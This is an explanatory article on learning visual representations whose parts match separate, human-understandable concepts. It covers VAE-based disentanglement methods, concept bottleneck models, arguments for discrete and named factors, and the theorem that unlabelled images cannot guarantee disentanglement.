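# Learning visual representations made of separate, human-understandable concepts

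## Factors, concepts and disentangled codes

A computer vision model turns an image into a list of numbers, known as a representation or code, and works from that list instead of the pixels. People can rarely interpret these numbers. In concept-based disentangled representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to make each number, or small group of numbers, stand for one thing a person could name, such as an object's shape, its colour or the length of someone's hair. Two groups of researchers arrived at this aim differently. One looked for statistical structure in images and expected the parts to make sense to people. The other started with a list of words and trained models to assign each word a value.

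### One picture, two codes

A single picture from 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-drawn images of a coloured object in a room, can illustrate most of the basic ideas. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) lists six factors of variation, or ways in which the pictures differ: floor colour (10 values), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4) and viewing angle (15, from −30 to 30 degrees). Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 480,000 images. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers, but six numbers are enough to identify it.

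If we number each factor's values from zero, a picture might have floor colour 0 (red), wall colour 3, object colour 5, size 2, shape 1 and viewing angle 7 (straight on). A disentangled code for this picture can be a list of these values. Each position in the list is a latent dimension that follows one factor.

An entangled code can hold the same facts. One such code subtracts a third of the six numbers' total from every entry. Here the total is 18, so every entry drops by 6. Suppose the object's colour then changes from 5 to 8 while the rest of the scene stays the same.

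| Code | Object colour 5 | Object colour 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled | (0, 3, 5, 2, 1, 7) | (0, 3, 8, 2, 1, 7) |
| Entangled | (−6, −3, −1, −4, −5, 1) | (−7, −4, 1, −5, −6, 0) |

Only one number changes in the disentangled code, while all six change in the entangled code, where the fact that the floor stayed red can't be seen from any single position. The entangled code still holds all the information, since applying the same rule to it a second time recovers the original six numbers.

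Trained networks show the same contrast. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder (a network that maps pictures to codes) on 3D Shapes without labels, then rotated the finished code, which is a reversible remixing of its coordinates much like the rule above. Sweeping one factor with the other five fixed moved many coordinates a little before the rotation, but only one after it. A linear predictor could read the factors equally well from both versions, with an R² of 0.861, where 1 is perfect. But the one-to-one match, the average correlation between each factor and the coordinate paired with it, rose from 0.640 to 0.921. Even the lower score overstates how well the unrotated code separates the factors, because true factors scrambled by a random rotation also scored 0.64 in a synthetic test in the same paper. How much information a code contains (its informativeness)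 therefore tells you little about how the code arranges it, and vice versa.

*Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the common definition, that a single latent dimension should respond to changes in a single factor and stay relatively still when other factors change. Requiring a single dimension is too strict. Colours form a wheel, so object colour 9 is next to object colour 0, but a single number puts them at opposite ends of a scale. Two numbers that mark a point on a circle keep them next to each other. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins and colleagues, 2018) gives a more formal definition that allows for this. It starts from the ways a scene can change, such as a shift in hue, and requires each kind of change to act on its own part of the code, which may have one or more dimensions.

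### Separate, discrete, named

A concept is a factor, or a value of a factor, that people recognise and can name. "Object colour" and "red" are concepts, while the step between two neighbouring greens probably isn't one. The distinction matters when people label images. In *Is Disentanglement all you need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) point out that annotators almost never have access to the process that produced an image. They argue that the labels therefore describe concepts, because annotators record the factors as people perceive them.

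A code is discrete when each of its dimensions takes one of a small set of values instead of any number on a scale. It has semantic grounding when part of it is reliably tied to a meaning that people share, usually expressed by a word. A code can be disentangled, discrete or semantically grounded without having either of the other two properties.

The rotated code of Zheng and colleagues separates the factors but does not identify which concept each coordinate represents. Its coordinates are continuous, and the theory behind it guarantees recovery of the factors only up to their order and sign. Coordinate 4 might represent wall colour with the sign reversed, for example, but finding out requires comparing it with labelled pictures.

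A merely discrete code could come from sorting the pictures into fifty clusters by pixel similarity and giving each picture its cluster's number. Cluster 17 might contain pictures with reddish floors and greenish walls, whatever the object. Each picture's code is then a single whole number that combines several factors, and no word describes the combination.

A merely named code could be a score between 0 and 1 for how warm a picture's colours look. People understand "warm" and would roughly agree on the scores. But the score depends on the colours of the floor, wall and object, and it varies continuously.

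The disentangled code in the table can have all three properties because the people who drew the pictures kept a record of the settings they used, which a model given only pixels does not have.

### Autoencoders and the VAE

An autoencoder learns a short code from pictures alone by compressing them. An encoder reduces the 12,288 numbers of an image x to, say, ten, and a decoder uses those ten to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the image and its reconstruction, which *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) writes as ‖x − x̂‖. This objective doesn't favor a readable code over an entangled one, because a decoder can learn to undo the mixing rule from the table and rebuild the picture just as well.

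The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, makes the code noisy and ties it to a fixed distribution. For each latent dimension the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets the code to z = μ + σε, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that z. Writing the draw in this form keeps μ and σ outside the randomness, so ordinary gradient training can adjust them. Training then maximises

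E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation E averages, over the noise, the log probability that the decoder assigns to the true image. If the decoder treats pixel errors as normally distributed with a fixed spread, this log probability is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to constants. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q(z | x), the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for this image, is from the prior p(z), which is chosen in advance. The prior usually has independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

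With normal distributions, each dimension adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the penalty. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the dimension adds zero, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the image. A dimension that places an image precisely, say at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, adds about 3.8. Using a dimension is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the rebuilding error by more than the penalty it adds. Kingma and Welling derive the whole expression as a lower bound on the log probability of the image under the model, which is why other work calls it the evidence lower bound.

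Wang and colleagues suggest that the independent dimensions of the prior may explain why VAEs sometimes disentangle simple images, and report that plain VAEs do poorly on harder datasets such as celebrity faces and rendered chairs. Many later methods put more weight on the VAE's penalty term or add another. But unlabelled images alone can't guarantee disentanglement, because infinitely many codes fit them.

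The basic set-up is still in use. In experiments on 3D Shapes, *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) uses ten latent dimensions for the six factors and takes the means μ as the code. It trains without factor labels and uses the true factor values only to score the result.

### Where the aim came from

The goal is older than the VAE. In the review *Representation Learning* (2012; journal version 2013), Bengio, Courville and Vincent proposed that a learning algorithm's success depends on its representation because some representations "entangle and hide" the factors behind the data more than others. They described an image as the joint product of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, with shadows that fall across objects and create edges where no object ends. They argued that a good representation would separate these factors, which are mixed together in the pixels.

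They distinguished this from invariance, which was then the more familiar goal. An invariant feature stays the same when something irrelevant to the task changes, such as pose in face recognition. That works if the task is known, but the same features often serve several tasks, and one of them may need the pose. They therefore advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

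The review offers hints about how to find the factors. Different factors tend to change independently of each other, and only a few change at a time in a sequence of real-world images. Some factors, such as an object's position in space, probably need a group of numbers to represent them. Bengio and colleagues left open how to turn "disentangle the factors" into a training objective that a computer can optimise, and whether fitting a good model of the data might already be enough.

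Names have almost no role in this programme. The review mentions them once, in passing, in the hypothesis that people named the categories they did because the data really do fall into clusters. If so, a method that finds the statistical structure should find categories close to the named ones. Much of the work on unlabelled images relies on a similar idea.

### Concept bottleneck models

The other tradition names the concepts before training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list, then makes its decision from those values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It dates back to at least 2009 but had become less popular after ordinary neural networks overtook it in accuracy. They resized one layer of a network to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match human labels for its concept.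 They tried this on knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the best versions graded arthritis slightly more accurately than a standard network (an error of 0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best version was less accurate, misidentifying 19.9% of photographs against the standard network's 17.5%. But with a bottleneck model, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the grade changes accordingly.

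In these models, labels ground the concepts from the start, but the concept values are often not discrete. In two of the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues compare, the final bird classifier receives real-valued scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Such scores can carry information that isn't part of the concept, which later work calls leakage. Labeling a unit also doesn't ensure that it responds to the right thing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) traced predictions back to the input and found that the named concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

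A few models combine the two traditions. *CoLiDR* (2024) describes one of them, GlanceNets, which uses a disentangling VAE to find factors and then pairs some of them one to one with named concepts.

### What a builder has to choose

Anyone building such a code has to decide which factors it should contain. In 3D Shapes, the factors are the renderer's settings, and they are independent because every combination occurs once. In other scenes, some factors depend on others. Wang and colleagues give the example of a swinging pendulum, where the position of the light and the angle of the pendulum together determine the shadow's position and length. A code that treats the shadow's length as a free factor would allow physically impossible scenes.

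Learning concepts can take many labelled images. In 2021, Kazhdan and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with VAEs trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. On 3D Shapes and a similar dataset of flat shapes, both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before they predicted concepts with more than 60% accuracy on average, though the bottleneck models needed fewer labels than the VAEs. Extracting concepts from a trained classifier took only 500 labelled images, but accuracy dropped for concepts that the classifier's task didn't depend on. Some later methods don't need hand labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a model trained on images with text, scores how well each concept fits each image.

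Whether to treat a factor as discrete or continuous depends partly on the factor. In experiments on 3D Shapes, Tonnaer treats shape as categorical and the other five factors as continuous, with the three colours cyclic. Concept bottleneck models often make even continuous factors discrete. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) converts a concept with k possible values into k yes-or-no concepts. This convention would turn the six factors of 3D Shapes into 57 questions such as "is the floor red?". The resulting code is easy to read, but by itself it does not record that size 3 lies between sizes 2 and 4.

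If the model can generate images, the most direct way to check the result is to change one part of the code and see how the image changes. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) encodes two 3D Shapes pictures, replaces one factor in the first code with its counterpart from the second, and generates a new picture. In its examples, the wall colour or the object's shape carries over and the rest of the scene stays the same. A few successful swaps are weak evidence about the dataset's 480,000 images, so researchers also compute scores over many images. Most of those scores require the true value of every factor, which nobody has for ordinary photographs.

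## Why separate, discrete and named factors are wanted

A code with separate, discrete and named parts takes extra work to build and can reduce accuracy, as it did for Koh and colleagues' bird classifier. Researchers hope such a code will let people understand and correct the model, let the model learn new concepts from few examples, and make later tasks easier. These hopes depend on different assumptions, and none of them requires the parts to be separate, discrete and named all at once.

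### Understanding and correcting a model

A person can find and fix the wrong part of a code if they know what each part means, each part can change without disturbing the rest, and the model's decision depends on those parts. Knowing what a part means requires names, and changing it alone requires separation. Whether the third condition holds depends on the model built on top of the code. Discreteness is only a convenience here, since it is easier to set "bone spur" to "no" than to decide whether 0.3 should have been 0.1.

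The entangled code from the 3D Shapes example shows what goes wrong without separation. To change the object's colour from 5 to 8, someone might raise the third entry by 3, from −1 to 2. The result decodes to (−1, 2, 7, 1, 0, 6) instead of (0, 3, 8, 2, 1, 7). Every factor has changed, the object has the wrong colour, and the floor colour is −1, which doesn't exist.

*Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) proposes that a representation is readable if a person can predict how a change in the scene would alter the code, and vice versa. Doctors who use a diagnostic model to plan treatment need this, as do programmers debugging one. But separating the factors isn't enough to make them readable. Whitney imagines a model of share prices whose best single dimension blends public opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about interest rates. This dimension might be the most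 independent axis in the data and still be harder to understand than three familiar quantities. He expects separate factors to be readable mainly in domains such as vision and hearing, where people already perceive the underlying structure.

### Learning a concept from few examples

Bengio and colleagues assume that most of what a learner learns about one factor applies across many settings of the others. For example, a learner that can recognise a red floor under a cube shouldn't have to relearn this when the object is a sphere. A standard result from learning theory gives an idea of how much relearning this could avoid.

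Suppose a learner receives random pictures from 3D Shapes, each with a yes-or-no label for some unknown concept. It has a list H of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and it picks any rule that agrees with all the labels. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives the number of examples m that is enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of rules on the list, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable probability of ending up with a worse rule. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the pictures agrees with the labels of m randomly chosen pictures with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Even if every rule on the list were that bad, the probability that at least one of them agreed with all the labels would be at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the bound. Slides from the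 University of Wisconsin credit it to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

The 480,000 images in 3D Shapes are combinations of only 57 factor values. If the concept has the form "this factor has this value", the list has 57 rules. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is then (4.04 + 3.00)/0.1 = 70.4, or 71 examples.

| Rules on the list | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
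| One factor has one value | 57 | 71 |
| Any combination of such conditions, at most one per factor | 958,320 | 168 |
| Any yes-or-no labelling of the images | 2^480,000 | about 3.33 million |

Any two of the 57 rules disagree on at least 13% of the images, so a learner that uses the 71 examples to find a rule from this list with an error below 10% has found the right one. In the last row, the bound is about seven times the number of images, so it is useless as an estimate of how many examples are needed. Learning is still hard in that case, because if any labelling is possible, the label of one image carries no information about the next, and a learner that guesses on unseen images gets half of them wrong. It would have to see about 384,000 of the 480,000 images to bring its overall error down to 10%.

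The bound depends only on the number of rules, and the same 57 rules exist whatever code the model uses, so the saving doesn't come from the disentangled code. The code does affect how long each rule is. The rule "object colour is 5" checks one entry in the disentangled code, but in the entangled code it has to subtract a third of the sum of all six entries from the third entry and check whether the result is 5. A learner restricted to one-entry rules can therefore express and find this concept only in the disentangled code. A learner with no preference for short rules gains nothing from the disentangled code.

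Lecture notes from the University of Washington restate the bound in terms of the length of a rule's description. At most 2^b rules have descriptions shorter than b bits, so with ε = 0.1 each extra bit adds about seven examples to the bound. Picking one of 57 rules takes just under 6 bits, and the bound is 71 examples. A rule with six weights and a target value, at 8 bits each, takes 56 bits, which raises the bound to 419 examples.

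Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that if one code is a reversible linear mixture of another, an ordinary linear predictor makes identical predictions from both. The choice of code matters only when the predictor is limited to a few coordinates, because mixing can spread a rule that needs one factor over many coordinates. In their simulations, the disentangled code had a clear advantage only when examples were scarce and the task used a small share of the factors.

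This advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studies learning algorithms whose predictions don't change when all the inputs are rotated, including multilayer neural networks with symmetric random starting weights. In the worst case, the number of examples such an algorithm needs grows at least linearly with the number of input features, even if only one feature matters. Logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero needs a number that grows only logarithmically. The rotation that Zheng and colleagues applied to their code would make no difference to a rotation-invariant learner. The difference between linear and logarithmic growth is minor with six factors, but it could be large for a code with thousands of dimensions.

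The argument that few examples are enough therefore depends on separate factors, a learner that prefers short rules, and a concept that involves few factors. Discrete factors make the rules easy to count, though Ng's result also covers continuous inputs. The argument doesn't require the factors to be named. The figure of 71 excludes the data used to learn the code.

### Reusing the code for later tasks

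Bengio and colleagues also expect different tasks to share factors, with each task depending on a small subset of them. If a representation already separates the factors, a model would have little left to learn for each new task.

This assumes that the code has kept the factors the new task needs. Whitney compares several descriptions of a room. A single bit for "there is a dog" serves one task. A list that records whether there is an animal, whether it is furry, and its size and colour would also help to detect a gorilla. That list couldn't locate the couch, but a full 3D model of the room could. Reuse depends first on how much information the code keeps, and a fixed list of named concepts can limit reuse by leaving things out.

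Once the information is there, Lachapelle and colleagues' result applies again, so this benefit is mostly the few-example benefit repeated across many tasks.

### The argument from human language

Names also let a person specify a new concept without giving any examples. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, uses the phrase "cyan pentagon", which most readers have probably never seen but understand at once. Similarly, 57 words and a fixed word order would be enough to describe all 480,000 pictures in 3D Shapes.

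Kirby explains this structure through iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from people who learned it the same way. Nobody hears every possible phrase, so a language survives only if learners can rebuild it from a sample. An arbitrary label for a whole scene is lost if no learner hears it, but learners can work out a phrase they have never heard if it combines familiar parts.

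Laboratory experiments support part of this account. Kirby and his colleagues started with random names for 27 moving shapes (three shapes, three colours, three movements), taught each participant half of the names, and used that person's answers to teach the next. After ten generations the languages were easy to learn, but only because they had lost most of their words; one had only two left. In a later experiment, pairs of participants also had to communicate with the language before passing it on, and the words developed one part for shape and another for texture. When the same pair kept communicating without new learners, the names stayed arbitrary. Structure appeared only when the language had to be both easy to learn and useful for telling things apart.

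*Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to neural networks and connects it to description length. By its counting argument, if the 27 scenes have three-part names with three possible symbols for each part, there are 27! (about 10^28) ways to give every scene its own name. Only 3! × (3!)³ = 1,296 of them use one part for each factor. Specifying one of these takes about 10 bits, compared with about 93 for an arbitrary assignment, so a preference for short descriptions favours separate factors here too.

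Discreteness alone doesn't produce this structure. On 3D Shapes, Ren and colleagues found that a nearly discrete code and repeated relearning improved predictions for new combinations of factor values only when combined. In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) also argue that discreteness is not enough, and they first train their models on groups of images that share a single concept.

The human evidence also has a weakness, because the experimenters built those scenes from a regular grid of factors. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* (Carr, Smith and colleagues, 2016) instead used random triangles, with about 6 × 10^15 possibilities and no obvious categories. When participants had to communicate, structure emerged inside the words, but it was subtler and not straightforwardly compositional. The factor-by-factor languages may therefore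 partly reflect how the scenes were built.

### For and against discrete values

Words are discrete even when the things they describe are not. Carr and colleagues give the example of "bottle", "cup", "flask", "glass" and "mug", which divide a continuous range of drinking vessels. Discrete values can match such words directly, and people can list and count these values.

Discrete factors also resist small errors. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) note in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* that two discrete messages that are close enough together must be identical. Suppose an object's colour is coded as 5 and passes through 100 steps, each of which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without rounding, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 1, enough to turn colour 5 into colour 4 or 6. If each step rounds to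 the nearest whole number, the value changes only when a single error exceeds 0.5, which happens less than once in a million steps. However, rounding exaggerates differences near a boundary, where 5.4 becomes 5 and 5.6 becomes 6.

The main argument against discreteness is that size, angle and colour are continuous. Burgess and Kim list every factor in the 3D Shapes dataset except shape as evenly spaced samples from a range. The 15 viewing angles are about 4.3 degrees apart, so a code with 15 values can't represent the views in between. A finer division would leave fewer examples for each value. The boundaries are also partly conventional, since languages divide the same range differently.

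Rotation is hard to represent with either a continuous or a discrete code. In *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a collection of flat shapes, each shape turns through a full circle in 40 steps. A single continuous dimension can't give every angle its own value without a jump somewhere, even though the picture barely changes at that point. Forty unrelated labels avoid the jump but lose the information about which angles are neighbours. Two continuous numbers solve both problems, as they do for the colour wheel. Even then, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its picture doesn't determine the angle.

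Discreteness can also make information harder to use. On 3D Shapes, Elberg and colleagues' discrete code scored higher for separation than a continuous VAE variant (0.112 against 0.045, both low). But a small network identified categorical factors less accurately from the discrete code (0.453 against 0.702). It seems more sensible to decide whether each factor should be discrete than to make the whole code discrete.

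### Concepts that overlap

Human concepts often depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues expect a hierarchy in which people define abstract concepts in terms of simpler ones. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the common definition of disentanglement implies that latent dimensions are statistically independent. If real concepts aren't independent, disentangling them may look like the wrong goal.

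Factors can be separable without being independent. If someone deleted most of the 3D Shapes pictures in which a large object isn't red, size and colour would become correlated, but every remaining picture would keep its six-number code, and a change of colour would still change only one entry. Whitney requires only that two causes be distinguishable and not always occur together, like sunlight and electric light in a room. Under Lachapelle and colleagues' definition, the code must match the true factors up to order and scale, regardless of how often their values occur together.

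Correlation still makes learning harder. If "large" and "red" agree on 95% of the training pictures, a learner can mistake one for the other and still meet the 10% error target. If they always agree, the learner can't tell from those pictures which one the label refers to.

Overlap in meaning is a harder problem, because nothing can be crimson without being red. A code with an independent dimension for each word would allow impossible descriptions, such as "crimson but not red" or "a dog but not an animal". A builder can instead keep hue as the factor and treat colour words as overlapping regions of it, or arrange the concepts in levels. Either way, words and dimensions no longer match one to one, and a person who corrects "red" to "no" must also change "crimson".

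## Learning factors from unlabelled images, and why that is not enough

Training a VAE requires no labels, so the easiest way to get a code with separate factors would be to adjust the VAE's objective until they appear. Researchers proposed several adjustments between 2016 and 2018, and some of them produced very clean codes on simple images. A theorem published in 2019 showed that images alone can't guarantee separate factors without extra assumptions. The same paper reported an experiment with more than 12,000 models, in which the random starting point affected the results about as much as the choice of method.

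### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the VAE's penalty by a number β, so that training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, the formula is the ordinary VAE objective. It comes from a constrained problem, which is to rebuild the images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below some limit. In that derivation β is the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily the KL divergence is penalised, so a larger β corresponds to a tighter limit.

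As in the ordinary VAE, each latent dimension adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the divergence, and an unused one adds 0. A dimension with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 adds ½(2.25 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22), or about 2.25 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With β = 4, this dimension is worth using only if it raises the log probability of the image by more than 9 nats, compared with 2.25 in the ordinary VAE.

The encoder can reduce this penalty by not using the dimension or by making it less precise. For example, increasing σ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the penalty from 2.25 to 1.44 nats but makes the reconstruction blurrier. As β rises, details that affect few pixels drop out of the code first.

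In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) showed the effect on images of a single blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. In the ordinary VAE's code, a small step along a dimension usually moved the spot slightly, but at some points the spot jumped or a second one appeared. They attribute the difference to noise in the code. A tighter limit makes the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes confuses them, and this adds the least reconstruction error when images with neighbouring codes look alike.

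### Why the dimensions sometimes line up with factors

A smooth code can still be entangled. If two dimensions hold an object's position and size, rotating the axes by 45 degrees keeps similar images next to each other, but each dimension then mixes position and size. Burgess and colleagues suggest that training favours the unmixed code because the encoder adds noise to each dimension separately and different factors need different amounts of precision.

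A small calculation shows how this could work. If the codes match the prior overall, μ² + σ² averages 1 over the dataset, and the average penalty for a dimension is −ln σ. Suppose the decoder needs the noise to be at most 0.1 in position and 0.5 in size. If each factor has its own dimension, the penalty is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, or about 3.0 nats. If the axes are at 45 degrees to the factors, the noise in both factors has variance (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2. The smallest penalty that keeps position accurate is then 4.6 nats, with both σ₁ and σ₂ set to 0.1. The mixed code therefore adds 1.6 nats per image, which β then multiplies. But if both factors needed the same precision, the penalty would not favour either code.

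Burgess and colleagues tested part of this idea on dSprites, a set of images of flat shapes. They gave a decoder the true factors through a noisy channel and slowly raised the channel's capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the channel carried only position, divided equally between horizontal and vertical. Size entered at about 6 nats. The decoder's images showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. So most factors do differ in how much they help the decoder. Horizontal and vertical position don't, so the argument can't explain why a β-VAE usually gives each its own dimension. Higgins and colleagues observed this alignment but note that nothing guarantees it. It may depend on the positions filling a square, whose sides differ from its diagonals.

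The same experiment led to a training method that later work calls AnnealedVAE. It replaces the fixed multiplier with the penalty γ|KL − C| and gradually raises the target C, so that factors can enter the code one after another. This gave sharper reconstructions than the original β-VAE, but on rendered chairs, Burgess and colleagues couldn't say exactly which factors the dimensions should represent.

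Too large a β also entangles the code, because it leaves too little capacity for all the factors and several of them have to share it. Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 for dSprites, 5 for chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for celebrity photographs. They recommend choosing β by using some labels or by looking at how the images change along each dimension. Both methods need a person who already knows what a good factor looks like.

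One test uses a simple classifier to guess, from a model's codes, which factor the experimenters held fixed. On dSprites, their β-VAE scored 99.2% on this test, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary VAE. But a high score does not show that a model has learned every factor. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) found a β-VAE that scored 100% while ignoring rotation altogether.

Success also depended on the data. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a forerunner of the β-VAE work, reports that codes became more entangled when the training images left more gaps in the range of shapes. Having fewer images wasn't the only cause, since the same VAE could separate the factors in a gap-free subset of about 55% of the images.

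### Penalising dependence between dimensions

A larger β penalises several things at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, divide the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

I(x; z) measures how much information the code carries about the image. TC(z), the total correlation, measures how strongly the dimensions depend on one another across the dataset. The last term measures how far each dimension's overall distribution is from the prior. Raising β reduces the total correlation, which seems desirable, but it also reduces the information about the image. This blurs the reconstruction and can remove whole factors from the code.

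The total correlation is the KL divergence between the distribution of codes, q(z), and the distribution they would have if each dimension kept its own distribution but varied independently. For normally distributed codes, *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the formula ½(ln|diag Σ| − ln|Σ|), where Σ is the covariance matrix and diag Σ is Σ with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. Two dimensions with a correlation of 0.8 have a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.64), or 0.51 nats, compared with 0 for two independent dimensions.

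The β-VAE's noise is independent in each dimension for any single image, but this doesn't guarantee independence across the dataset. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two requirements generally conflict, and concludes that performance should peak at some finite β, which matches what Higgins and colleagues found.

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE therefore keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. Computing this quantity exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset for every code, so they estimate it in three steps:

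1. Take a batch of codes and shuffle the values of each dimension separately, so that one picture's first value might end up with another picture's second value. This keeps each dimension's distribution and destroys the dependence between dimensions.
2. Train a small network, the discriminator, to output the probability D that a code is genuine and not shuffled.
3. Average ln(D/(1 − D)) over genuine codes. If the discriminator can't tell the two kinds apart, D is 0.5 and the estimate is 0. If D is 0.8 for every genuine code, the estimate is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

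The VAE and the discriminator train together, and the VAE adjusts its codes to lower the estimate. The estimates were consistently too low in Kim and Mnih's tests, but the true total correlation still fell during training. β-TCVAE, by Chen and colleagues, has an equivalent objective but estimates the total correlation directly from a batch of images, so it doesn't need a discriminator.

On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on a stricter test that Kim and Mnih devised, against 0.73 for the β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. On 3D Shapes, the best runs of both methods scored a perfect 1.00, but across many runs both had trouble separating shape from size. β-TCVAE's results also varied between runs. It had the highest median score in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but the lower half of its runs could still do badly, and success became rarer when the factors were correlated. On celebrity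 photographs, Chen and colleagues identified 15 attributes in its code, but one dimension encoded both moustaches and glasses, and another encoded both smiles and shadows.

DIP-VAE uses a simpler penalty, which pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). DIP-VAE-I applies this penalty to the means μ, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the noisy codes z. The penalty removes linear correlation but can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have uncorrelated coordinates, even though one coordinate determines the other up to its sign.

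Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary for separating independent factors, but not sufficient. A code made of pure noise has a total correlation of 0, and so does a rotated version of a perfectly disentangled, normally distributed code.

### InfoGAN

InfoGAN, from 2016, rewards information instead of limiting it. It builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. InfoGAN sets aside a few of the generator's inputs as a code c and adds a network Q that tries to read c back from the generated image. Training then rewards the generator and Q for a high value of

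E[ln Q(c | x)] + H(c),

where H(c) is the entropy of the code, or how uncertain its value is before anyone sees the image. The whole expression is a lower bound on the information that the image carries about c. For a code with four equally likely values, H(c) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If Q always gives the correct value a probability of 0.9, the reward is 1.28 nats. If the generator ignores the code, Q can't do better than 0.25, and the reward is 0.

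InfoGAN can easily use discrete codes, whereas the VAE methods above need continuous ones for their usual training. But a code that Q can recover isn't necessarily disentangled, since in principle Q could recover any reversible mixture of its parts just as well. Kim and Mnih trained a more stable version on dSprites, with four continuous codes and a three-valued one intended for shape. It learned only size properly and used the three-valued code for position instead. They suspect that the method is sensitive to network design. Higgins and colleagues note that InfoGAN's continuous code captured either the viewing angle or the width of chairs, while a single β-VAE captured both. But InfoGAN sometimes found factors that the β-VAE didn't separate cleanly, such as sunglasses in celebrity photographs.

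*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) describes a GAN that combines the two approaches, using a network like Q and a total correlation penalty estimated as in FactorVAE.

### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled images don't determine which code is disentangled. An example with two factors shows why.

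Suppose a renderer draws each image from an object's size z₁ and brightness z₂, measured so that both follow a standard normal distribution, and suppose they are independent. Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Squaring and adding the formulas for u₁ and u₂ gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so the rotation leaves this distance unchanged. The rotation also preserves areas, so the pair (u₁, u₂) has the same density as (z₁, z₂). Therefore u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables.

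The rotation is reversible, with z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2. A second renderer could start from u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and pass the result to the first renderer. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies.

But the two renderers have different factors. An object with size 1 and brightness 0 has u = (0.71, 0.71). If only its brightness rises to 1, u becomes (0, 1.41), so both of the second renderer's factors change. A method that learns only from images gets the same data from both renderers, so it can't determine which one drew them. The code it learns must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the renderers. The same argument works for infinitely many other angles.

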